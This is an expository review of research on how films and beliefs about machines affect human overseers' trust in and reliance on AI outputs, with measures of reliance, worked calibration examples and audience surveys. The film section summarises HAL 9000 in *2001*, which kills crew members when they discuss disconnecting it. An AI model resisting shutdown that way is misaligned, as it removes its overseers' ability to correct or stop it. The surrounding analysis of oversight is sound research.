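# How cultural stories about machine intelligence shape the calibration of human overseers

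## What it means for an overseer to be calibrated

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist looks over brain scans in which a program has marked a possible bleed, and a court officer reads a risk score before making a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers bring to the work ideas about machines from films, news reports, advertising and the wider culture. One common idea is the hyper-rational image, the picture of AI as a purely logical, unbiased and nearly infallible reasoner. Researchers in communication, psychology and engineering have asked whether such ideas change how far people go along with a system, and whether this helps or hurts them in catching its errors. The answer depends a good deal on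 what researchers measure, because "trusting AI" in everyday speech covers both an opinion about a machine and what someone does with its output.

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, to include developers who watch for a slow decline in a system's performance and compliance officers who enforce regulations. It classes decisions about single outputs as real-time oversight, which is where a belief about machines would have its most direct effect. It also describes levels of success. At the lowest, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A higher level is error detection, which means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the person overrides the wrong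 outputs, leaves the right ones alone, and does better with the system than either would alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so merely signing off on every output would not qualify.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well or mean well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. Lee and See borrowed a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but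 not have time to switch it on. Another may doubt a system but follow it anyway because checking would take all afternoon.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Lee and See give cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground without the crew intervening. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected the automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, is one cause of over-reliance, but an overseer who checks carefully and still misses a well-hidden error has also over-relied.

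Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires because they are cheap, but the answers only loosely predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 study, compared participants' scores on a trust scale with how often they followed an AI system's advice. The correlation was .425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

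How much people trust an AI can differ widely from how much they rely on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a 2026 interview study, found that students relied heavily on AI even though they complained of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The study attributes their lower trust to doubts about the AI's competence, and their continued reliance to the fact that asking a machine is socially easier than asking a human expert.

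People also sometimes say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high, according to research reviewed in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments about equally in response to both. Reported trust and behavior differ partly because many questionnaires mix items about the system's abilities with items about the respondent's willingness to depend on it. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate the two.

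A person's general disposition to trust is no better a guide to behavior. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier work found overall propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale for "complacency", meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. That explanation is a guess, but the figures are enough to show that a trust score cannot stand in for a record of errors caught. If a film raises viewers' ratings of AI, it has changed their attitude, but how they would respond to a wrong output has to be measured separately.

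### Measuring what overseers do

Most experiments on reliance use a three-step procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a person's profile and predict, for example, whether that person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predict again. Nearly every measure of reliance is based on the difference between the participant's two predictions.

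Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and revises the estimate to 130. The weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75, because the person moved three-quarters of the way to the advice. A value of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means that it replaced the person's own estimate. A high weight of advice is evidence only of reliance, because the measure does not depend on the true figure. If the true figure was 140, moving to 130 cut the person's error from 40 to 10, but if it was 105, the same move raised the error from 5 to 25.

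For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do take the truth into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which come down to two fractions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
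- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

A perfect overseer would score 1 on both measures. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten still used an older scheme, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person gave that answer before seeing the advice.

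The newer fractions can be calculated only if the overseer gives an answer before seeing the system's output. In many real jobs that output is already on the screen when the overseer opens the case, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. Asking for an answer in advance may also make people defend it, which would make them look more stubborn in the laboratory than they are at work. Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

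Signal detection theory offers a third approach. Researchers first used it to study people who had to pick faint signals out of noise, such as radar operators. An operator who reports many aircraft may have sharp eyes or may simply report at the slightest flicker, and the theory separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. In this setting, sensitivity is the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and response bias is the general tendency to accept or reject outputs regardless of their quality.

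Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas for advice taking. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. Then:

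sensitivity: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

response bias: c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

A d′ of zero means the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

Berger and colleagues applied this to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the person and the AI initially disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked reluctance to change one's mind. The more frequent fault in these experiments was ignoring correct answers from the AI, whereas public worry is mostly about people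 who believe whatever a computer tells them. However, the participants who had to answer first may have been unusually attached to their answers.

### Two overseers and a hundred outputs

Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how often the system is right. Lee and See defined it in terms of trust, but an overseer does good or harm by acting, so a definition based on reliance is more useful for oversight. This definition has a weakness, which an invented example shows.

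Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Overseer A accepts 80% of its outputs regardless of quality, and so accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Overseer B examines each case and accepts 76 right outputs and 4 wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the outputs, which matches the system's accuracy, so both are perfectly calibrated by the overall rate, even though A accepts four times as many errors as B.

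Suppose that A now watches a flattering film about artificial intelligence and begins to accept 95% of outputs, still without regard to quality.

| | A | B | A after the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| Right outputs rejected | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 2.49 | 0 |
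| Response bias (c) | −0.84 | −0.40 | −1.64 |

After the film, A accepts exactly as many correct outputs as B, but A's sensitivity is still zero, and A now rejects only one error in twenty. Counting only the correct outputs accepted would wrongly suggest that the film had made A an excellent overseer.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies often conflate how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that the standard measures, accuracy and agreement rates, can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they say yes.

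An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found such a shift. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Visible agreement still made people follow the advice more, but it did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

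Like that cue, a cultural story is the same for every case. A film about brilliant machines can't help a radiologist decide whether the program misread a particular scan. So a story's direct effect should be on an overseer's general willingness to accept a machine's output, and there is no obvious way for it to raise sensitivity.

A story could lower sensitivity, though, by making careful people careless. Suppose B comes to trust the system so much that B accepts every second output without reading it. Among those 50 unread outputs, B accepts 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones. B checks the other 50 as before, and accepts 38 right ones and 2 wrong ones. B now passes 12 errors instead of 4, and d′ drops from 2.49 to about 1.71. This is a plain case of automation bias, and for an organisation that depends on people like B, it is worse than any effect the film had on A.

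### When accepting more is an improvement

A flattering story about a machine does not necessarily do damage, because the overseer's alternative is their own judgment, which may be worse than the machine's.

Suppose that A, after setting an output aside, decides the case alone and is right 60% of the time. Before the film, A gets 64 cases right by accepting and another 12 by deciding alone, for a total of 76. After the film the figures are 76 and 3, and the total is 79. The film has made A's decisions better. Had A been right 90% of the time when working alone, the total would have fallen from 82 to 80.5. The break-even point is 80%, the system's own accuracy. For someone with no sensitivity, the general rule is:

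share of right decisions = own accuracy + acceptance rate × (system's accuracy − own accuracy)

Accepting more of the AI's advice helps whenever the bracket is positive, as it was in one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people tried to pick out fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Deferring more often would have improved their results without any gain in discernment. In another dataset, where people classified book reviews as positive or negative, deferring more often would not have helped, because people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%.

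The rule implies that if the system is better than A, A does best by accepting all 100 outputs, which gives 80 right decisions. A would make fewer right decisions by matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy, as calibration seems to recommend. But if A accepts everything, A contributes nothing and the organisation could save A's salary. Oversight is worth paying for only when the overseer has some sensitivity, or when the system may fail in ways that its past accuracy does not reveal.

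Totals also treat all mistakes as equal. Before the film, A made 24 wrong decisions, of which 16 were system errors that A failed to catch and 8 were A's own. Afterwards there were 21, of which 19 were the system's and 2 were A's. If the system's errors are the dangerous ones, or if they all fall on the same group of people, the change may do more harm than good despite the three fewer mistakes. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the film moved A a little closer to synergy and further from error detection. Whether more reliance is an improvement therefore depends on whether the overseer or the system judges the cases better, and on which errors the overseer is there to stop.

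### From a story to a decision

If stories about machines affect oversight, they presumably do so through a chain of effects:

exposure to a story → belief about machines → trust → reliance → calibration

The belief at this step in the chain may be the whole image of machines as hyper-rational, or something narrower, such as the machine heuristic or the perfect automation schema. The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that something is objective and accurate because it comes from a machine. The perfect automation schema combines high expectations of automation with the view that it either works perfectly or is useless.

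Lee and See's account of trust in automation allows for cultural influences. They say that initial trust comes from experience of similar situations, some of it second-hand, through reputation and gossip. A person's general disposition to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on. A film is a more remote second-hand source, so it probably has the most influence on people who are new to a system. Lee and See also warned in 2004 that very little research had examined personal, organisational or cultural influences on trust in automation.

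A story can enter the chain in at least three ways, and researchers study each of them differently.

Cultivation is the slow shaping of beliefs about the world by repeated exposure to media portrayals. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed the idea for television, arguing that heavy viewers came to see the world as more violent than light viewers did because television drama was so violent. If this also happens with AI, decades of films about computers that never get a fact wrong would leave overseers with a general belief that computers are reliable, which they would bring to every system. The natural way to look for this effect is a survey that compares people's viewing with their beliefs, but a correlation could also arise because people who already admire machines seek out films about them.

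Priming brings an idea to mind just before a judgment. A radiologist who watches a clip about a flawless computer at lunch may read the first scan of the afternoon with that computer in mind. Experimenters can assign the clip at random, which rules out the possibility that radiologists who already trusted computers chose to watch it. But an effect that lasts ten minutes may have no bearing on a year of work. Priming studies in social psychology have also often failed to replicate, so a single positive result deserves some suspicion.

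Framing means describing the same thing in one way rather than another. A supplier can describe a system as right in 80 cases out of 100 or as wrong in one case out of five. The system is identical, so a difference in acceptance must come from the wording, which makes framing the easiest of these effects to test cleanly. But descriptions often carry information as well. Someone who hears that a system performs "at expert level" has a reason to expect accuracy, and relying on it more may be sensible, at least until the description turns out to be false.

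However a story reaches overseers, it will probably change their reliance on AI less than it changes their trust. Trust scores have a correlation of .425 with following advice. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, a story that raised trust by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for a film, would raise reliance by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. This calculation could also underestimate a story's effect. The students who distrusted AI but used it constantly were responding to something that a trust scale does not measure, and a story could likewise change what people do without changing their stated opinions.

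A full test of the chain would therefore vary the story, record people's beliefs and trust, have them judge a mixture of right and wrong outputs, and count separately how many of each they accept. It would also need to measure their accuracy without the system, because otherwise nobody could tell whether people who accepted more outputs had become less vigilant or were sensibly deferring to a system more accurate than they are.

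## Robot films and what viewers take from them

A film can teach people to expect a flawless machine only if it shows them one. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the clearest example. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake and that all of them are incapable of error. This is the hyper-rational image in almost pure form, and the rest of the film contradicts it. HAL predicts that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts fetch the part, test it and find nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error. When the astronauts talk about disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation.

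Even the purest example of the image has no single obvious effect on viewers. The two astronauts are quite good overseers. They check a confident output, find that it is wrong and decide to stop relying on the system. A viewer who learned from the plot would do the same, but one who mainly remembers the system's calm voice and spotless record might check less.

Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is a kinder version. He calculates faster than anyone else on the ship, forgets nothing and has no emotions for most of the series. His lack of emotion makes him socially awkward but dependable in a crisis, and his crewmates routinely act on his calculations.

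Two other stock characters, the killer machine and the companion, are more familiar. The killer machine, such as the assassin in *The Terminator* (1984), is dangerous because it is so good at its job. The companion, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* or the rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL-E* (2008), is loyal, endearing and often a little clumsy. Companions can also calculate risks. In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), C-3PO puts the odds against surviving an asteroid field at about 3,720 to 1, and the pilot, Han Solo, ignores the figure and flies through.

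Viewers don't group logical machines such as HAL and Data together. In *Great Expectations*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) asked 433 people with a European background to rate the robot characters they remembered, from negative to positive. A factor analysis, which groups characters that viewers rate alike, put HAL with the Terminator and Data with R2-D2 and WALL-E. Whether a machine is good or evil is separate from whether it is ever wrong. This limits the audience research, because most of it concerns how warmly people feel about robots.

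Many people do hold something like the hyper-rational image. Horstmann and Krämer cite a 2005 survey of more than 2,000 people, most of whom expected robots to be precise, reliable, rational and perfectionist, and not to be alive or able to feel. But films need not be the cause, because people would get much the same impression from pocket calculators and factory robots.

### How common each picture is

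Stories about artificial servants are much older than computers. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* traces them to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges women of gold to help in his workshop. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, whose artificial servants rise up against their masters.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and sorts their main themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

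| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

The killer machine belongs under uprising, and the companion mostly under gratification. The infallible reasoner has no row of its own, perhaps because nearly every row depends on the machine being competent. A machine that kept making mistakes, for example, would be unlikely to free people from work or make them redundant.

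Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) classified fictional AI differently in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They chose 115 systems with the help of six critics and a writer from a Japanese science fiction association, compared them on nine characteristics, and found four clusters: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The clusters differ along two dimensions, intelligence and humanity. HAL would presumably score high on intelligence and low on humanity.

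*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) uses text-analysis software to study 565 pages of plot summaries for 113 films from the Internet Movie Database. It identifies four representations of AI, based on whether the AI is an individual or a whole system and whether it works for or against humanity. Skynet, the network that sends the Terminator, would be a system working against humanity, and WALL-E would be an individual working for humanity.

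None of these classifications separates machines that make mistakes from machines that don't, so they can't be used to estimate how common the hyper-rational image is. *Fictional robots as a data source in HRI research* (Kriz, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) comes closest to an answer. According to Horstmann and Krämer's summary, film robots consistently had humanlike cognitive abilities, and these abilities correlated with what respondents expected of real robots. However, having humanlike cognitive abilities doesn't mean that a robot never makes mistakes.

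### People who know robot films like robots more

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) reports an early survey of 132 people at a London film screening, where the film turned out to be *Blade Runner*, and another 155 online. Participants marked which of twelve robot films they had seen and filled in the Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale, which covers unease about robots with emotions, robots' influence on society and dealing with robots in person.

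Riek and colleagues found that the more robot films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes toward robots were. The correlation was −.281, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. The researchers had chosen half the films for their positive portrayals of robots and half for their negative ones, but the relationship held for the total number seen.

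They also tested each film separately. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E* had slightly warmer attitudes, with correlations of .12 or .13. The other films, including *2001*, showed no significant association. The three positive results are doubtful. The paper describes all its tests as corrected for multiple comparisons, but the statistics it reports correspond to uncorrected p-values between about .03 and .05. The usual correction for twelve tests multiplies each p-value by twelve, which would leave none of the films close to significance.

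For *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films with a robot in them and describe how they felt about the robots. People who listed more films were less anxious about robots. This held even when the robots in the films were threatening, although cultivation theory might predict that frightening portrayals make people more frightened. In *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, Penn State's account of the work, Waddell calls this one of the most surprising results. Attitudes were more positive still among people who recalled humanlike robots or robots that aroused sympathy.

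Recall is an odd measure of exposure to robot films. Of the 379 people in this survey, 160 named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three. Because everyone named at least one, the survey can't compare people who know robot films with people who don't. Someone who had seen fifty such films could score the same as someone who had seen three. The number of films a person named may also depend on their memory or how much they care about the subject.

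The same pattern appears in surveys about AI. In a 2020 survey by the University of Delaware, 55% of Americans who didn't watch science fiction favoured developing AI, and support was higher among avid viewers. For *Artists or art thieves*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) asked 1,035 people in the United States about programs that generate images. Those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to think the programs would take jobs. People can evidently welcome a technology while expecting harm from it, and a single scale from negative to positive doesn't capture this.

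### What viewers think robots can do

For oversight, what people think a machine can do matters more than whether they like it. Horstmann and Krämer studied this question in the most detail. They began by interviewing thirteen students about robots in daily life. Nine brought up robot films, and seven mentioned the fear of robots rising against humans. The students expected robots to have abilities such as doing mathematics and storing knowledge. They mentioned empathy more often when describing what they would like robots to have.

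The survey of 433 people found the same split. On a five-point scale, participants gave robots an average of 3.56 for machine-like skills and 1.56 for human-like ones. Horstmann and Krämer then used a statistical model to find what was associated with higher skill ratings. Their measure of "robot experiences" combined contact with real robots, exposure to news reports and documentaries about them, and the number of fictional robots a person remembered. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure rated robots' skills about 0.36 standard deviations higher. They in turn were more likely to expect robots to become part of everyday life.

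This is the best evidence from any of the surveys that media exposure is associated with a belief in capable machines, but the 0.36 is not the effect of films. Fictional robots contributed most to the combined measure, with a loading of .66, but reports about real robots had a loading of .52. A person who has watched a documentary about factory robots has some reason to think that robots are skilful. All participants also answered the questions in the same order, and Horstmann and Krämer acknowledge that the questions about fictional robots may have influenced later answers.

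The model accounts for enthusiasm about technology, which was associated with more experience of robots and higher estimates of their skill. People who felt in control of technical devices also had more experience of robots, in life or on screen, but expected less of them. Horstmann and Krämer suggest that technical competence makes people more realistic.

The more negatively perceived robot characters people knew, the more they expected robots to break free and threaten humans (a standardised coefficient of .28), but they were not significantly more anxious about humanoid robots in general. Frightening films may therefore lead people to expect a future threat from robots without making them dislike robots today. That would fit the other surveys, in which people who knew films like *The Terminator* were no more hostile to robots than anyone else. It would also fit the results from Brewer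 and colleagues, whose viewers liked AI art but expected it to lead to job losses.

An overseer would need a belief about how often a robot will be wrong, which is more specific than anything Horstmann and Krämer measured. Someone may think that a robot is good at mathematics and still expect it to get one problem in five wrong.

### A replication with 49 cases

In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) repeated part of Sundar and colleagues' design with 410 US residents who roughly matched the adult population. Participants first described in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named up to three robot characters from books, up to three from films and television, and up to three from games, and rated how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray, rated its mental and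 moral capacities and their trust in it, and said whether they would accept an invitation to work with it on a project.

The descriptions were more mundane than the films. The most common keywords were "tasks", "programmed", "human", "perform" and "machine", and none of the 25 keywords the analysis identified concerned logic, accuracy or error. Nearly 72% of participants mentioned programming. They trusted Ray's abilities about as much as the others did, which is not what we would expect if people think of programmed machines as reliable.

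The number of characters people recalled predicted neither the content of their descriptions nor their judgments of Ray. This seems to contradict Sundar and colleagues, but the regressions included only 49 of the 410 participants. The number of cases in a regression is the sum of its degrees of freedom plus one, and Banks reports F(6, 42) for the descriptions and F(8, 40) for the judgments.

The averages are odd in the same way. Participants recalled an average of about 2.1 characters from the screen, 0.6 from print, 0.4 from games and 0.4 actual robots, which adds up to 3.5. Yet Banks gives the average total as 6.63, with a minimum of 4. The total seems to have been available only for a small group who had named at least four characters. With 49 people, a simple correlation as strong as Riek and colleagues' would reach significance only about half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence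 that recall makes no difference, and very little evidence about people who know few robot characters or none.

Among about 400 people, those who remembered good and sympathetic characters were more inclined to trust Ray, to credit it with feelings and to accept the invitation. The relationship was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7% of their variance, but it agrees with Sundar and colleagues' result. WALL-E, Data and, surprisingly, the Terminator were among the characters who most often received the highest sympathy ratings.

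The trust ratings covered Ray's reliability as well as its sincerity. Sympathy for WALL-E is no evidence that a different robot does its job well, so if that sympathy makes viewers trust Ray more, they are making a mistake. But some people give high ratings to everything, which alone could produce a weak correlation between two sets of seven-point ratings.

If films do influence viewers through sympathy for the characters, HAL in *2001* and Data in *Star Trek* should have quite different effects, even though both represent pure logic. People's confidence in a real machine might then depend more on whether they liked a fictional one than on how rational the fictional one was.

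### Whether films change viewers or attract them

Riek and colleagues concede that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. This interest may explain the correlations, and the link between films about threatening robots and warm attitudes toward robots makes that explanation more likely. *The Terminator* seems unlikely to make people fonder of robots, but people who already like robots would have reason to remember it.

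Riek and colleagues propose instead that getting to know robots on screen works like getting to know members of an unfamiliar group, which research on attitudes to groups of people calls parasocial contact. Schiappa (2023), in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*, cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies in which positive portrayals were associated with less prejudice (r = −.23) and negative ones with more (r = .31), so familiarity alone did not make people friendlier. If fictional robots worked the same way, killer machines should have made Sundar and colleagues' participants more anxious. They didn't, which suggests either that robots are different or that the surveys were mostly identifying fans.

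Stein and Banks (2023), in *Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models*, ran an experiment that assigned exposure to positive and negative portrayals of robots. Many of the participants' beliefs and attitudes stayed the same, but the portrayals slightly changed their ideas of what robots are and how much distance they wanted to keep from humanoid ones. Because exposure was assigned, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys offer, and it suggests a modest influence. It can't rule out a larger effect from decades of viewing, since a single experiment adds only a little to what people have already seen.

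Brewer and colleagues used a nationally representative US panel to study changes in support for AI. Following technology news predicted these changes, but watching science fiction did so only under certain conditions. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research, likewise concludes that the genre's influence on lay people depends heavily on context.

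Surveys might also miss part of the influence. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 referred to it without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight brought it up anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

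If people who never watch the films learn the story through jokes, memes and conversation, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate its effect. If everyone has absorbed the same image, the comparison would show no difference. However, the interviewers asked students to imagine very good and very bad futures 50 to 100 years away, and such questions tend to make people think of science fiction. People may never think of the Terminator during routine work with an AI system, such as checking invoices.

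The students had mainly absorbed stories about killer machines. They easily described uprisings and machine dictatorships, but their good futures were vaguer and often amounted to robots doing housework. Few took the films literally. Six of the 60 called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and the typical view was that it exaggerates real problems. A few reacted against the gloomy portrayals and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter report no comparable set of stories about machines that are always right.

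The students interviewed in 2024 and 2025 also relied less on films than those interviewed before ChatGPT, because they had used AI themselves. Much of the older research describes people who had little besides films to base their views on. Only about one in ten of Horstmann and Krämer's participants had ever encountered a social robot. By June 2025, 46% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2025) that they interacted with AI about once a day or more.

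### From liking robots to accepting outputs

Participants in these studies said how they felt about robots, what they thought robots could do and, in Banks's study, whether they would accept a hypothetical invitation. They never had to accept or reject an output that might be wrong, so the studies did not measure reliance and provide no information about participants' sensitivity or calibration.

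*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of .425 between trust scores and following advice, which allows a rough estimate of how much the attitudes might affect reliance. Suppose, generously, that Riek and colleagues' correlation of .281 is wholly causal and that their scale measures the same thing as trust in an AI system. Suppose also that films affect reliance only through trust. The correlation between films seen and reliance would then be .281 × .425, or about .12, and films would account for about 1.4% of the variance in how far people follow a machine.

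The surveys are also mostly about robots with bodies, while many overseers work with software that displays a score or a marked-up image. The most consistent finding in the audience research is that people who feel sympathy for robot characters think better of robots. People may not feel that sympathy for a risk score, which has no face or story.

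## The belief that machines are objective

People who feel no sympathy for a risk score may still believe it because a machine produced it. This shortcut, called the machine heuristic, is the closest concept in psychology to the image of machines as hyper-rational, and it could apply to any software labeled "AI".

### A rule of thumb from a news experiment

The idea grew out of an experiment on online news. S. Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass gave people identical stories but attributed the selection to news editors, other users, the participants themselves or the computer. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had.

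In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) suggested that people were probably applying the rule that if a machine chose the story, the choice must be objective and free from ideological bias. He proposed this rule after the fact, and it only partly fits the results. Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that the computer had no similar advantage over the editors in credibility, where a belief in objectivity ought to matter most. The best-liked source was other users, who are not especially neutral.

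In Sundar's broader theory, features of digital media carry cues that can trigger rules stored in memory. When a reader sees "AI" in a byline, the rule about machines comes to mind and the reader judges the article by it. This happens only if the reader notices the cue, can easily recall the rule and sees it as relevant to the judgment. People are often unaware of the process and just feel that the article is credible. Sundar also expected machine-like interfaces to strengthen the effect and humanlike ones to weaken it, so a bare number should trigger the rule more readily than a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner.

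*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as giving an item's category but no evidence about the item itself. A label, like a film about AI, therefore can't help an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones.

In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a questionnaire to measure belief in the machine heuristic, which they define as an assumption that machines perform better. This is broader than the belief that machines are objective. They drew statements from this definition and from an open-ended survey of 270 people, then gave the statements to another 448 people and used factor analysis to see which answers went together. They checked the resulting seven-item scale in a third survey.

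Waddell used a shorter measure, asking 820 Americans whether a news story written by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias". The average answer was 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical participant rejected the rule when it was spelled out. But Waddell concedes that agreeing with a rule is different from using it, and people may follow one without noticing.

### Believing the rule and applying it

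In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, in the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and more objective, and the information as more accurate. Whether the source was a human or an AI made no significant difference in the full sample. But with about 117 people per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was 0.37 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

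This result doesn't fit the theory well, because a rule about machines should raise people's ratings of the bot without changing their ratings of the journalist. Jung and colleagues found a difference between the two sources among strong endorsers, but only in a post hoc analysis, which is more likely to produce chance results. They suggest that people now recognise AI labels without treating the sources differently, and call this the "evanishing effect". A more ordinary explanation, as with the ratings in Banks's robot study, is that some people rate everything highly.

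The study also did not assign participants their belief in machines. Someone whose navigation app and spam filter have worked well for ten years may endorse the heuristic because of that record. That experience could then explain both the belief and the high ratings. The influence could also run the other way, if reading a convincing article by an algorithm makes people think better of algorithms.

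Waddell came closer to a causal test by randomly assigning the byline on a story about the weather or the stock market. Participants saw either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". If the theory is right, the algorithm byline should increase agreement with the heuristic, and that agreement should make the story more credible. The byline raised agreement by 0.20 points, which was not significant (p = .09), and each extra point of agreement went with 0.10 points more credibility. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Apart from this effect and a similarly negligible one through perceived bias, the algorithm byline lowered credibility by 0.27 points.

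Many readers didn't notice the byline. At most 53% could say afterwards whether the author was human, unless a note before the story had told them who wrote it. Nearly everyone who saw the note could, and the algorithm's story lost credibility only with these readers. Overseers generally know that they are checking an AI system, so they are more like the readers who saw the note.

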